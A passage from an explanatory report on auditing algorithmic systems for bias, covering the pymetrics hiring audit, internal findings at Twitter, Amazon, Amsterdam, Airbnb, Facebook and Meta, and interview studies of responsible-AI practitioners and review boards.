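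pymetrics says that every model it uses meets the four-fifths rule's minimum ratio of 0.8. Before launch, it tests each model on a "bias group", which typically contains over 10,000 past players who stated their sex and race. The result can depend on where the company sets the cut-off, as these invented figures for 1,000 men and 1,000 women show.

| Cut-off | Men above it | Women above it | Ratio | Four-fifths rule |
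|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% of players | 530 | 470 | 0.89 | Passes |
| Top 30% of players | 345 | 255 | 0.74 | Fails |

pymetrics tests its models at both cut-offs, so it would reject this one. If its data scientists can't find a model that is both accurate and fair enough, they go back to the client and reconsider which employees to learn from.

In summer 2020, a team from Northeastern University checked whether pymetrics did this. In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues call their work a "cooperative audit" because they were outsiders whom the company had let in. pymetrics employees spent a day explaining their methods, then gave the auditors the code for seven models recently built for clients, a blank template, and the full data for one model. The auditors did not tell pymetrics which tests they would run.

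They investigated five questions:

- **Does the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly?** It does, for two sexes and five racial and ethnic groups.
- **Do the models use sex or race as an input?** They do not. pymetrics uses this information only to test a finished model.
- **Could a client trick the system into approving a biased model?** The auditors tried to do so with manipulated data and failed. They had in mind, for example, a client that has one employee play the games 50 times and then invents 50 people.
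- **Could a careless or dishonest employee release a biased model?** The software would not prevent it. pymetrics relies on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable.
- **Does the way pymetrics fills in missing data hide bias?** Some groups had more missing results than others, but the auditors tried several ways of filling the gaps and the model they tested still passed.

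The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed the audit. They also noted that the people in the bias group might differ from those who apply for a particular job, a weakness they could not fully check. The company told them that it retests its models on real applicants after launch and withdraws any that fail, but the auditors did not examine that process.

### Who paid, and what the auditors agreed not to ask

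Because pymetrics was paying for the audit, Wilson and colleagues took precautions and published the contract and budget. The university received the money as a grant, in full, before they delivered their findings. They kept the right to publish bad results after giving pymetrics 30 days to fix any problem. They had considered working unpaid, but thought this would exploit the graduate students and set a precedent that only well-funded people could follow.

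These terms prevented pymetrics from withholding payment for a bad result, but an auditor who hopes for similar work from other companies still has a reason to be agreeable. The company also had some say over what the public saw. At its request, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues removed a section of their original report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, that described how the company trains its models. The auditors say that the pymetrics employees who co-wrote the later conference paper did not alter the methods or results.

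Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* rates Wilson and colleagues' audit of pymetrics well above ORCAA's audit of HireVue. ORCAA read HireVue's documents about a single assessment and talked to staff and outsiders, but did not analyse the data or the models itself. Brookings notes that the academics who did the more thorough audit had other sources of income. It also advises auditors not to assume good faith. Wilson and colleagues assumed that the code and data they received were the real ones, though they got some confirmation by watching a pymetrics employee build a model live.

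The dispute over scope is more important. The auditors agreed beforehand not to question pymetrics' choice of the four-fifths rule and not to test combined groups such as Black women. US regulators do not treat such groups as separate protected groups, and pymetrics feared a legal dispute if it chose a less accurate model to meet a standard the law did not require. A model could therefore pass this audit and still disadvantage Black women, much as General Motors escaped blame in the DeGraffenreid case.

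The auditors also did not check whether the games can identify good employees, a limit Wilson stressed in HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022). Wilson and colleagues, who are computer scientists, said that judging the games was beyond their expertise. Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury object in *A Silicon Valley love triangle* that technical audits of hiring tools often skip the assumptions behind the tools' claims. Their objection is strong, because a model that picked applicants by coin toss would easily pass the four-fifths rule with a large enough group but would not help an employer find good employees. Auditors following SMACTR would ask about the purpose of the games during scoping.

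### Four million applications later

A later study, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), used pymetrics' records of about 4.2 million real applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. pymetrics supplied the data but could not edit or block the research.

Overall, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. But US guidelines apply the rule to each job, and an average can hide large gaps. In this invented example, a vendor screens applicants for two jobs.

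| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Job B | 70 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 1.17 |
| Both jobs | 100 of 200 | 110 of 200 | 0.91 |

The vendor passes overall, though a Black applicant for job A has a much worse chance than a white one.

Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately and found adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions that had enough data. They counted a position only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was too large to be plausibly due to chance. For example, if the models recommend 15 of 30 white applicants and 11 of 30 Black applicants, the ratio is 0.73, but the gap could easily be due to chance. If they recommend 150 of 300 and 110 of 300, the ratio is the same, but the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers also adjusted for having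 tested hundreds of positions. Without this adjustment, the share is 17.6%.

About a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to the affected positions. If the models had recommended Black applicants for those positions at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 applications would have got through. *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

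Wilson and colleagues confirmed that the code tests each model on the bias group, and they had pointed out that a model can pass this test and then fail with actual applicants, so the 2026 results don't mean that they made a mistake. Because the two studies used different cut-offs and the later data include applications from both before and after the audit, the results can't show whether the audit made pymetrics' models better or worse. They do show that a careful audit before launch is a poor guide to what happens after launch.

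Bommasani and colleagues also found a harm that nobody could detect by auditing one model. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. pymetrics reuses each person's game results for up to 330 days, so someone who plays badly once may miss out on several positions.

### What process audits and technical audits can verify

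AstraZeneca's auditors carried out a process audit, which examines how an organisation builds and manages its AI. The hip-fracture team carried out a technical audit, which examines the system itself. The pymetrics audit was mostly technical, but its finding about the checklist and the second reviewer concerned a process.

| Question | Process audit | Technical audit |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company have rules for AI, and do its staff know them? | Yes | No |
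| Do teams follow the rules? | Partly, since the auditors rely on what staff tell and show them | Only where the rules are built into the code |
| Is this model accurate and fair on test data? | No | Yes, by the measures the auditors choose |
| Will next year's models be safe? | Some indication, if the process stays the same | Little, unless the same tests apply to them |
| What happens to people once the model is in use? | No | Only with data from real use |

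Mökander and Floridi argue that process audits need less access to confidential material and can improve systems before they are built. They accept that an audit without technical tests can't verify how an AI system affects people over time, and they regard process and technical audits as complementary.

If the two teams had swapped places, AstraZeneca's auditors would have found a written fairness policy, a long checklist and a second reviewer at pymetrics, and would probably have been impressed. They would have missed any programming error in the formula for the ratio. Wilson's team could have tested any model that AstraZeneca gave them, but they would not have learned from testing one model that the company had no list of the others.

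Technical audits also vary in what they can explain. *A Code-Level Audit of X* points out that most outside researchers study a platform's outputs, which reveal its effects but little about their causes. Wilson and colleagues could read the code, so they could explain why their attempts to get a biased model past the tests had failed.

Either kind of audit can cover the last row of the table only if someone collects results from real use. Bommasani and colleagues needed a special agreement with pymetrics to get these results. An employer's own auditors could calculate the ratio for each job every few months from records the company may already hold, as long as enough applicants state their race. About 60% of applicants in the pymetrics data had not stated theirs.

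## What happened after internal findings

Outsiders can seldom trace an internal finding through to a decision, but disclosures by companies, leakers and reporters make it possible in a few cases. Most involve studies by an organisation's own researchers or engineers, without the stages and artefacts of a full internal audit. In each case, though, employees found a problem with a system and someone above them had to decide what to do.

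### How the public hears of an internal finding

Birhane and colleagues point out that companies rarely publish what their internal audit teams write about particular products. Outsiders learn of such work mainly when a company announces it, an employee leaks it, or reporters investigate after a scandal. The known cases are therefore a biased sample, because companies would rather announce faults they have fixed, and employees have more reason to leak faults that managers ignored.

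Suppose a company's staff report 1,000 faults and managers fix 300 of them, or 30%. If the company publishes 30 of the fixed faults and employees leak seven unfixed ones, outsiders see 37 cases, 81% of them fixed. If, with the same 300 fixes, the company publishes only three fixed faults and employees leak 21 unfixed ones, outsiders see 24 cases, 12.5% of them fixed.

Known cases therefore can't show how often internal findings lead to change. They are more useful for explaining why a particular finding did or didn't.

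### Twitter stops cropping most photographs

In 2018, Twitter began using a model to crop photographs to fit its timeline. The model predicted which part of a picture people would look at first, and the software centred the crop there.

Twitter tested its image-cropping model for bias before launch. Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) describes how staff put two faces from different groups into one image, recorded which face the model preferred, and repeated this 200 times for each pair of groups. They found no racial or gender bias. In autumn 2020, users complained that the model favoured white faces over Black ones, and the company tested it again on a larger dataset.

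This time, Twitter found bias in its image cropping model. A model that treated two groups equally would choose each half the time. *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (Twitter, 2021) reports differences from that baseline of 8% in favour of women over men, 4% in favour of white people over Black people, and 7% in favour of white women over Black women.

The first test was probably too small. If the 4% means that the model chose the white face 54% of the time, a test with 200 pairs would miss that bias about four times in five.

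Users had also complained that the model cropped photographs of women to their chests or legs. Twitter's staff checked 100 pictures of men and 100 of women and found that in about three of each hundred, the crop centred on something other than the head, such as the number on a sports shirt. An outside audit, *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, found that the crops users had described did occur in full-length photographs taken in front of logo-covered backdrops. An internal test can miss a fault because the testers chose easier pictures.

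In March 2021, Twitter began showing standard-shaped photos in full on its phone apps, and soon extended this to everyone. Its researchers had concluded that people should decide how to crop their own photos, even if engineers could make the cropping model perfectly fair.

On October 1, 2020, while Twitter still believed that its tests had found no bias, it promised to rely less on automatic cropping, so the 2021 study did not start this change. The complaints are the more likely cause, though the study may have persuaded managers to complete it. The benefit is easy to trace, because the model can't cut people out of photographs it no longer crops.

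### Amazon and Amsterdam drop tools that worked badly

In 2014, Amazon engineers started building software that rated job applicants from one to five stars. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), citing five people familiar with the project, reports that by 2015 the company had realised the software did not treat men and women equally when rating candidates for technical jobs.

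Amazon's AI-based hiring tool had learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's", according to Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*. Amazon made the software treat such terms as neutral, but it could not be sure the tool wouldn't discriminate in other ways, and it abandoned the tool by early 2017. Amazon said its recruiters had never used it to evaluate candidates.

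Bias may not be the main reason the company dropped the tool. The version of Dastin's story in Arab News (2018) adds that the tool was returning results almost at random, and a company has little reason to keep such a tool even if it is fair. The bias may have hastened the decision or merely given the staff a more interesting explanation for it. The people who found the bias also worked on the system, so Diakopoulos would probably call their work an evaluation rather than an audit.

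Amsterdam's case is much better documented. In early 2023, reporters asked the city for documents on a model called Smart Check. The city gave them the code and later ran their tests on its own data. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* sets out the results.

Smart Check was a model for selecting which welfare applications to investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, and more than half of their investigations of applicants found no wrongdoing. The city wanted fewer investigations and a higher share that were justified. Its staff trained the model on 3,400 past investigations to score each application using 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets and number of known addresses.

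They then had to choose a measure of fairness. The table converts Lighthouse Reports' figures for the first version of the model into numbers per 1,000 applicants.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone flagged | 40% | 33% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone who should not have been | 26% | 44% |

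The city used the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one. By the measure in the third row, however, the model was biased against Dutch applicants, because a larger share of the Dutch applicants it flagged were flagged wrongly. When the true rate of faulty applications differs between two groups, narrowing the gap on one of these measures will widen it on another.

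The staff also measured the bias of the city's caseworkers, which few organisations do before replacing people with a model. The caseworkers erred in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging more women and more Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the team gave past faulty applications from people with a non-Western nationality less weight in training and those from people with a Western nationality more. In tests, the gap between the two groups nearly disappeared.

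From June to August 2023, the city tested the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged for investigation, and Dutch applicants fared worse than non-Dutch ones. The model also increased the number of investigations without getting better at finding faulty applications. Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to a cut-off score that was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Raising the cut-off would have prevented the extra investigations, but the reversed bias is harder to explain.

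The project team wanted about another year to improve the model, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the elected official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), he said that he would have struggled to justify a biased algorithm and that other parties would rightly have criticised him.

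Of these cases, Amsterdam's decision came closest to following from an internal finding, because the official cited the finding and overruled the builders. He had other reasons too. The model was no better than the caseworkers, and the Dutch government had fallen in 2021 over a childcare benefits scandal in which the state wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud.

An earlier objection, made without test results, had achieved less. The Participation Council, whose 15 members include people on benefits, persuaded the city to drop some variables, including age. But when the council called for an end to the whole experiment in March 2022, the city continued with it. The data protection officer and the consultancy Deloitte had both approved the project.

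It is less clear that ending the pilot left people better off. It spared some people a needless investigation, but the city went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased. The city promised a report on human bias in the process but has postponed it several times.

### Airbnb halves a gap in booking success

The home-rental company Airbnb has published the same measure of harm at two dates, which is rare. It calculates how often guests get a booking after they click "Reserve", by perceived race, the race other people are likely to assume a guest to be. *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data* (Basu, Berman and colleagues, 2022) sets out the company's method, following feedback from outside reviewers, including privacy campaigners and two people from ORCAA.

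The first two rows below come from Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024), and the others follow from them.

| | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, Black guests | 91.4% | 94.8% |
| Success rate, white guests | 94.1% | 96.2% |
| Gap | 2.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Failed bookings per 1,000, Black guests | 86 | 52 |
| Failed bookings per 1,000, white guests | 59 | 38 |
| Black guests' failure rate ÷ white guests' | 1.46 | 1.37 |

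The gap in booking success between Black and white guests was "nearly cut in half" between 2021 and 2023, as Airbnb says, but most of the narrowing came from a general fall in failed bookings. White guests' failure rate fell by 36%, and the same percentage fall for Black guests would by itself have reduced the gap to about 1.7 points. Black guests were still 37% more likely than white guests to fail to get a booking in 2023, compared with 46% in 2021.

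Measurement seems to have influenced what Airbnb did. In 2018, the company stopped showing hosts a guest's photograph until they accepted the booking, an obvious remedy for discrimination. Airbnb reported in 2022 that this had closed only about a fifth of the gap. Its staff also found that Black guests had fewer reviews, and that guests without reviews are less likely to get a booking.

Airbnb therefore tried a different remedy. Some hosts let guests book instantly, without approval, but only if every previous host has recommended them. Airbnb relaxed its definition of a good record, which it expected to make at least five million more people eligible. It also made it easier for the booker's travel companions to receive reviews, and made waiting requests more prominent so that hosts would answer them.

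Airbnb credits these changes only "in part". It made 535 updates to its service in three years, had no comparison group for the whole programme, and is the only source of the data. The 2021 success rate for Latino guests also changed from 94.4% in the first report to 93.4% in the second. The lower number is probably right, because the first report also said that the widest gap was between Black and white guests.

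Outside pressure also preceded Airbnb's measurement project. The company had a civil rights audit in 2016, and the president of the campaign group Color Of Change says his organisation negotiated the project. Airbnb's *2024 update* (2024) was still its latest in September 2026, so the public can't tell whether the gap has narrowed since 2023.

### Findings that led to little change

In October 2021, five months after the cropping study, Twitter published another study by its own researchers. The researchers compared Twitter's algorithmically ranked timeline with one that shows the newest posts first, using a long-running experiment in which a random group of users never got the ranked version. The Quint reported that in six of the seven countries studied, the algorithm amplified politicians of the mainstream right more than those of the mainstream left.

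Twitter announced no change to the algorithm. It said the study showed what was happening but not why, and that it needed to find the cause before deciding "what, if any, changes are required". It argued that amplification would be a problem if it came from the algorithm's design rather than from how people used the service.

The reply is reasonable up to a point. Posts from one side might spread further because more people share them, and nobody had set a standard for how much difference between parties is acceptable. But the reply included no deadline, and the algorithm stayed the same in the meantime.

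Facebook researchers had identified a problem and a way to address it. A November 2021 Washington Post story, based on internal documents and interviews, describes a two-year project on the "worst of the worst" hate speech. The researchers asked more than 10,000 users to rate 75 real examples. Almost all of the ten rated worst attacked minorities, and white conservatives largely agreed with those ratings.

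According to an internal document from April 2020, about 90% of the hate speech subject to removal consisted of insults against white people and men, though the period it covers is unclear. The company had said publicly that its algorithms caught more than 80% of hate speech before anyone reported it. That figure doesn't distinguish mild hate speech from severe, so software that found 850 mild insults and missed 150 vicious ones would score 85%.

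The researchers proposed that the software automatically delete hate speech against only five groups at first: Black people, Jews, Muslims, LGBTQ people and people of mixed race. Threats of violence against anyone would still be removed. In February 2020, leaders including Joel Kaplan, the head of global public policy, rejected most of the proposal. They approved a narrower change that stopped the software from automatically deleting insults against white people, men and Americans.

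Andy Stone, the company's spokesman, replied that the company had adopted parts of the project. He said that adopting the rest would have meant fewer automatic removals, for example of posts calling women inferior. His objection has substance, since the proposal would have left out women and Mexicans at first. But a document prepared for Kaplan also warned of a backlash from "conservative partners", so the leaders probably considered more than the effect on users.

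A year earlier, in December 2020, *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments* (Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly, 2020) had described the same project as a major overhaul in its early stages, which could have led readers to a different conclusion. Only further leaks revealed how much the leaders had turned down.

Facebook also withheld the findings from the auditors it had commissioned. Laura Murphy, who led its civil rights audit, says the company told her that it did not record which groups hate speech targeted. Stone said that Facebook had approached the audit with "transparency and openness". Murphy had also led Airbnb's audit in 2016, so the choice of auditor can't explain why Airbnb published its figures and Facebook withheld its own.

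The evidence about what Facebook chose to show people is similar but thinner. In *Four times Facebook ignored its own research showing its platforms spread hate*, Beecham and Carter (2021) argue from press reports on leaked documents that the company repeatedly put engagement and profit ahead of efforts to reduce hate and misinformation. They work for Media Matters, an advocacy group that collects examples against the company, so their list can't show how often Facebook did follow its researchers' advice.

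### Meta automates most of its risk reviews

For years, product teams at Meta, Facebook's parent company, could not release an update to billions of users until human reviewers had assessed the risks to privacy, children and public debate. In *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks*, Allyn and Bond (2025) cite documents they obtained showing that the company later planned to automate up to 90% of these reviews.

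Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then confirms that it has met these requirements. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but the product team normally decides whether to request a human review.

Meta said it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people would still handle new and complex issues, and that it audits the automated decisions. It has also "invested over $8 billion" in its privacy programme, according to TechRepublic's *Meta's Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, 'Creating Higher Risks' Says Former Exec*. But according to documents that Allyn and Bond saw, Meta was considering automation in areas such as AI safety, risks to young people and violent content. Its office in Ireland was to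 keep making decisions about users in the European Union, where the law is stricter.

Automation could improve reviews if it frees people to spend longer on the hard cases. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for ten years, told the reporters that it could reduce duplicated work, though people would still need to check it. Zvika Krieger, Meta's former director of responsible innovation, was more worried, saying that product managers are not privacy experts and that Meta judges them partly on how fast they launch products.

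Whether auditors catch dangerous updates depends partly on how many automated decisions they recheck. Suppose the software approves 900 updates, nine of them dangerous. Auditors who recheck a random 50 would miss all nine about 60% of the time. They would do better to concentrate on updates that affect children or sensitive data, but only if the product teams, who fill in the questionnaires, identify these updates correctly.

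Allyn and Bond do not report how often the software and human reviewers disagree, so their story shows that the process changed but does not yet show that harm increased. EPIC's *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* criticises the policy and adds that Meta changed its chatbots' rules only after news outlets reported that the chatbots had sexual conversations with minors. Human reviewers might have missed that problem too, but Meta again acted after publicity.

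### What the cases with change have in common

Birhane and colleagues found that AI audits led to accountability only some of the time, and judged that journalists' audits had the most impact. They credited reporters with helping to end the use of a liver transplant allocation algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients. They also credited lawyers at the non-profit Foxglove with the reversal of an algorithm that graded British school-leavers. HireVue had commissioned its own audit, but it said it would stop analysing applicants' faces only after campaigners had complained to a US regulator.

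*Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) reads the review by Birhane and colleagues more optimistically, concluding that audits outside academia often lead to significant sanctions and changes, such as the British privacy regulator's fine for TikTok over children's data. However, Birhane and colleagues searched systematically only for academic audits and chose prominent organisations to represent the rest, such as ProPublica and The Markup for journalism. Their sample of non-academic audits therefore probably over-represents successes.

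They also think an audit's goal, target and communication can matter more than whether the auditor is internal or external. In the cases above, outcomes differed most by how much the organization would have had to give up to act on the findings.

| Case | Cost of acting on the finding | Outside pressure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter's cropping | Low, since the app could show the whole picture | Users' complaints | Twitter stopped cropping most photographs |
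| Amazon's recruiting tool | Low, since the tool barely worked | None known | Amazon dropped it |
| Amsterdam's Smart Check | About €535,000 already spent on a model no better than caseworkers | Welfare recipients, councillors, reporters | The city dropped it |
| Airbnb's bookings | Low, since more successful bookings also bring in money | Civil rights groups | The gap narrowed |
| Twitter's timeline | Possibly high, since the ranking is central to the product | Public debate about bias | No announced change |
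| Facebook's hate-speech software | High, since leaders feared accusations of favouritism | Civil rights groups on one side, conservatives on the other | Leaders adopted a small part |

Public pressure was not enough to bring about change, because it was also present in the two cases where little changed. At Facebook, it came from both directions. Reaching the people in charge was not enough either. Amsterdam's results reached an official who could stop the project and did, but Facebook's researchers also took their proposal to senior executives, who rejected most of it.

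A clear remedy helped at Twitter, where it was obvious how to stop a model from cropping photographs badly, but nobody knew how to make the timeline neutral. Facebook's researchers also had a detailed remedy, but it failed, partly because the details showed exactly whom it would leave out.

Six cases that came to light through announcements, leaks and records requests can't prove any of these explanations. No company in these cases gave up a profitable product because of what its own staff had found. Such a decision would have been strong evidence for internal audits.

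## Interviews and surveys of people who do the work

Most internal findings never reach the press, so researchers have to ask staff what usually happens to them. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 such studies. "Responsible AI" is the industry's name for work meant to make AI systems fair, safe and transparent, including internal audits, bias tests, documentation and review committees.

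Deng and colleagues searched for peer-reviewed studies published up to August 2025 and found none from before 2019. Researchers used interviews in 106 of the studies, with 27 participants on average, surveys in 28 and workshops in 26. Nearly everything in the review is what people say about their jobs, because researchers observed people at their own work in only three studies and ran a controlled experiment in only two. Tests like Bhat and colleagues' trial of a model-card tool are therefore rare.

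Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research. All nine know the field well, but they had also written studies that met their own criteria, so they were partly reviewing their own work.

### More procedures, but not much more priority

In the older studies, staff mostly improvised, testing a model for bias after a public complaint or because one engineer cared about it. In one study, developers came across biases "by happenstance". Many teams kept no record of how they had built a model.

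Studies from 2023 onwards describe a more orderly workplace. Many companies now employ responsible-AI specialists and have their own procedures for testing fairness. Some have mandatory checklists and internal audits. Teams fill in model cards and datasheets more often, and for some employees good documentation has become a performance target.

Part of this shift may come from whom the researchers interviewed. By 2023 they could recruit from responsible-AI teams that had not existed in 2019, and members of such teams will naturally describe more procedures. In one study in the review, Vaast avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023. The interviewees thought their field had come to take AI ethics more seriously, though this is evidence of a change in attitude rather than of more audits.

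More than 120 of the 161 papers, including most of those published since the start of 2023, also report that companies give this work low priority compared with building and launching AI. The review includes 107 papers from 2023 or later and 54 earlier ones, so even if every earlier paper reported low priority, at least 67 of the newer ones did too. Some newer papers use interviews conducted a year or two before publication, but that delay can't explain why most of the newer papers report low priority.

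Deng and colleagues describe understaffed teams working to deadlines set by product managers. Participants in several studies feared that their procedures were turning into "check-the-box" exercises, and others described documentation as a compliance task. Conditions are worse at startups than at large companies, since many startups are struggling to survive and have no specialists.

Formal procedures can spread while the attention each product gets shrinks. Suppose a company has four reviewers, who work 6,400 hours a year between them and review 40 products. Each product gets 160 hours. The company then makes reviews compulsory for all 400 of its products but hires nobody, so each gets 16 hours. A survey would record a tenfold increase in reviews, and the reviewers would tell an interviewer that they now just tick boxes. Both would be right. (AstraZeneca's audit took about 2,000 hours.)

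Lack of knowledge makes box-ticking easier. In a 2023 study that Deng and colleagues cite, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding what each one meant, then used the measures they picked to justify the model. If an audit checklist required only that the team test for fairness, they would pass.

Staff have found that regulation helps them get funding and people, sometimes before it takes effect. Managers who will not pay for a bias test on ethical grounds may pay for one if they expect a regulator to ask about it. This fits Selbst's expectation that companies without a strong sense of social obligation need an outside demand. But Deng and colleagues warn that vague rules could also produce the symbolic compliance that Edelman found in employment law.

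### Volunteers and checklists, 2019 to 2020

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019, just before Raji and colleagues published SMACTR. Eleven of the 26 did their responsible-AI work as volunteers, on top of their official jobs. More than half worked alone. Several companies set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models that were about to launch.

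Most of these organisations acted only under outside pressure. Staff learned to use that pressure in meetings by asking questions such as "What if ProPublica found out about ...?", a reference to the investigative news organisation. Some also argued that fixing a problem before launch is much cheaper than fixing it later, which is one of the four premises behind SMACTR. They found this hard to support with numbers, because companies measured them on revenue, clicks and customer retention, none of which show harms that were prevented.

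Rakova and colleagues also asked what helped, and people mentioned review boards, clear ways to take a problem to management, and ways to hold teams to their promises. At a workshop on the early results, several groups said that someone should first ask whether a system should exist, and that people at many levels should have a final veto over it. This is more than SMACTR offers, because its auditors have no such veto. But the participants had chosen to attend a session on responsible AI, and product managers might have answered differently.

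Around the same time, *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* described a fairness checklist that Michael Madaio and three colleagues developed with 48 practitioners from a dozen companies. They involved practitioners because the abstract principles of the time were hard to apply. According to a summary in *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, they recognised that a procedure alone cannot resolve conflicts between values. In the hiring example, a checklist can remind the team to compare men and women, but the company still has to decide how much accuracy to give up to narrow a gap.

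At the time, few people used fairness checklists in their daily work. By 2024, a later study by Madaio and colleagues had found data scientists and product managers rewriting checklist items to suit their own projects and building them into the tools they already used. This form of adoption is probably better than copying a template, because someone has to think about an item to rewrite it. But a team could also rewrite an awkward item until it is easy to pass.

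### The people who raise problems

In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues looked more closely at why recommendations stall by interviewing 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. One of the researchers, Andrew Smart of Google, also co-wrote the SMACTR paper.

Colleagues were mostly friendly to the ethics staff, but problems arose when a recommendation threatened a launch date. A former employee of a large technology company, whom the researchers call Morgan, said that sometimes no vice-president would back the team if it got in the way of a launch. Product managers controlled the time and money, and many teams asked for an ethics review only after they had trained the model. Reviews went better when they began at the design stage, as Raji and colleagues had hoped.

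Engineers also wanted a numerical threshold for fairness. When one interviewee recommended fairness tools to engineers, they asked, "What's the threshold? Is it 80%? 85%?" He often had no clear answer, and SMACTR does not specify a threshold.

Frequent reorganisations made the work harder. An intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out what earlier teams had tried. SMACTR's design history file would help, as long as someone kept it up to date and the next team knew it existed. It would not replace the personal relationships that ethics staff relied on to get anything done.

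Because they had no formal authority, people who objected took a personal risk. "Dave" started the AI ethics work at one company and later left, partly because he thought he might have to become a whistleblower and would have no protection if he did. Others worried about promotion because managers judged them on product targets. Several said that people from marginalised groups felt more pressure because the harms were more personal to them and colleagues were more willing to challenge them.

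Some staff got results. One interviewee avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams "make a better product". This approach works when a fix also improves the product, as it would for a smile detector that misses older customers' smiles, but it is less useful when the right answer is to drop a profitable feature.

### Two departures from Google

Many of Ali's interviewees mentioned Timnit Gebru as evidence of the risk. Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-wrote the SMACTR paper and led Google's Ethical AI team. Both left the company within about 13 months of the paper's publication, and Google disagrees with each of them about why.

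In late 2020, Google managers told Gebru to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of its Google authors. Gebru set conditions, including that Google explain who had reviewed the paper, and offered to discuss a leaving date if it refused. Google said it was accepting her resignation and that the paper had ignored relevant research. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her.

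Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021. The company said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of its systems. Mitchell said she had tried to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and to speak up about Gebru's firing.

The disputes are relevant to audit integrity because employees who believe Gebru's account have a reason to keep quiet, and Ali's interviewees treated the case as a warning. But neither dispute was about an internal audit of a product, so they don't show that Google ignored or punished an audit finding.

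### Cuts to whole teams

A company can also lose its auditors in a round of layoffs. In 2022, *Who Audits the Auditors?* listed Twitter's machine-learning ethics team among its examples of first-party audit teams. The team, led by Rumman Chowdhury, a co-author of Rakova's study, had published the studies of photo cropping and the ranked timeline. Elon Musk bought Twitter late that year and laid off the team along with about half of the company's staff. Because the layoffs were so broad, they do not show that he singled the team out, but they left nobody to follow up on the timeline study's open question about cause.

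Microsoft laid off one of its AI ethics teams in early 2023, while investing heavily in ChatGPT. It kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets rules for the whole company. A company can therefore keep its written procedures after laying off the people who help product teams apply them.

Responsible-AI staff may be especially likely to lose their jobs in a downturn because, unlike engineers who build new features, they have nothing visible to show when they prevent a scandal. One practitioner told researchers that such staff are often among the first to be laid off because they score badly on measures designed for programmers. Studies from 2024 and 2025 report some new specialist jobs, but the teams they describe are still much smaller than those that build the products.

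### Review boards

One remedy for weak auditors is to give the decision to a committee. For *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) conducted interviews in summer 2023 with 17 people who worked with AI or data science. Eight worked at organisations with a review board.

| Sector | What the board reviews | Who decides | How it measures success |
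|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Projects, according to risk | Board has no power to decide | None given |
| Technology | Documentation | Board has no power to decide | Not yet chosen |
| Health | Everything | Majority vote | Approvals; problems caught before launch |
| Health | Documentation | Unanimous vote | Not yet chosen |
| Health | Everything | The two chairs | Tools registered; reviews and their outcomes |
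| Health | Whatever developers submit | Board has no power to decide | None given |
| Finance | Everything, according to risk | Consensus | Number of overdue fixes |
| Finance | Everything, according to risk | Consensus | No public failures |

Four of the five boards with decision power had a measure of success, while none of the three without it did. Eight boards are too few to prove a link, but it makes sense that an organisation which lets a board stop a product would also want to know how well the board is doing.

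Counting approvals or registered tools shows only that the board is busy. Counting overdue fixes is better, because managers can see whether engineers made the changes reviewers asked for, a step that SMACTR assigns to nobody. "No public failures" is the weakest measure. If a company without a board would have one public failure every ten years, a useless board would appear to succeed in nine years out of ten.

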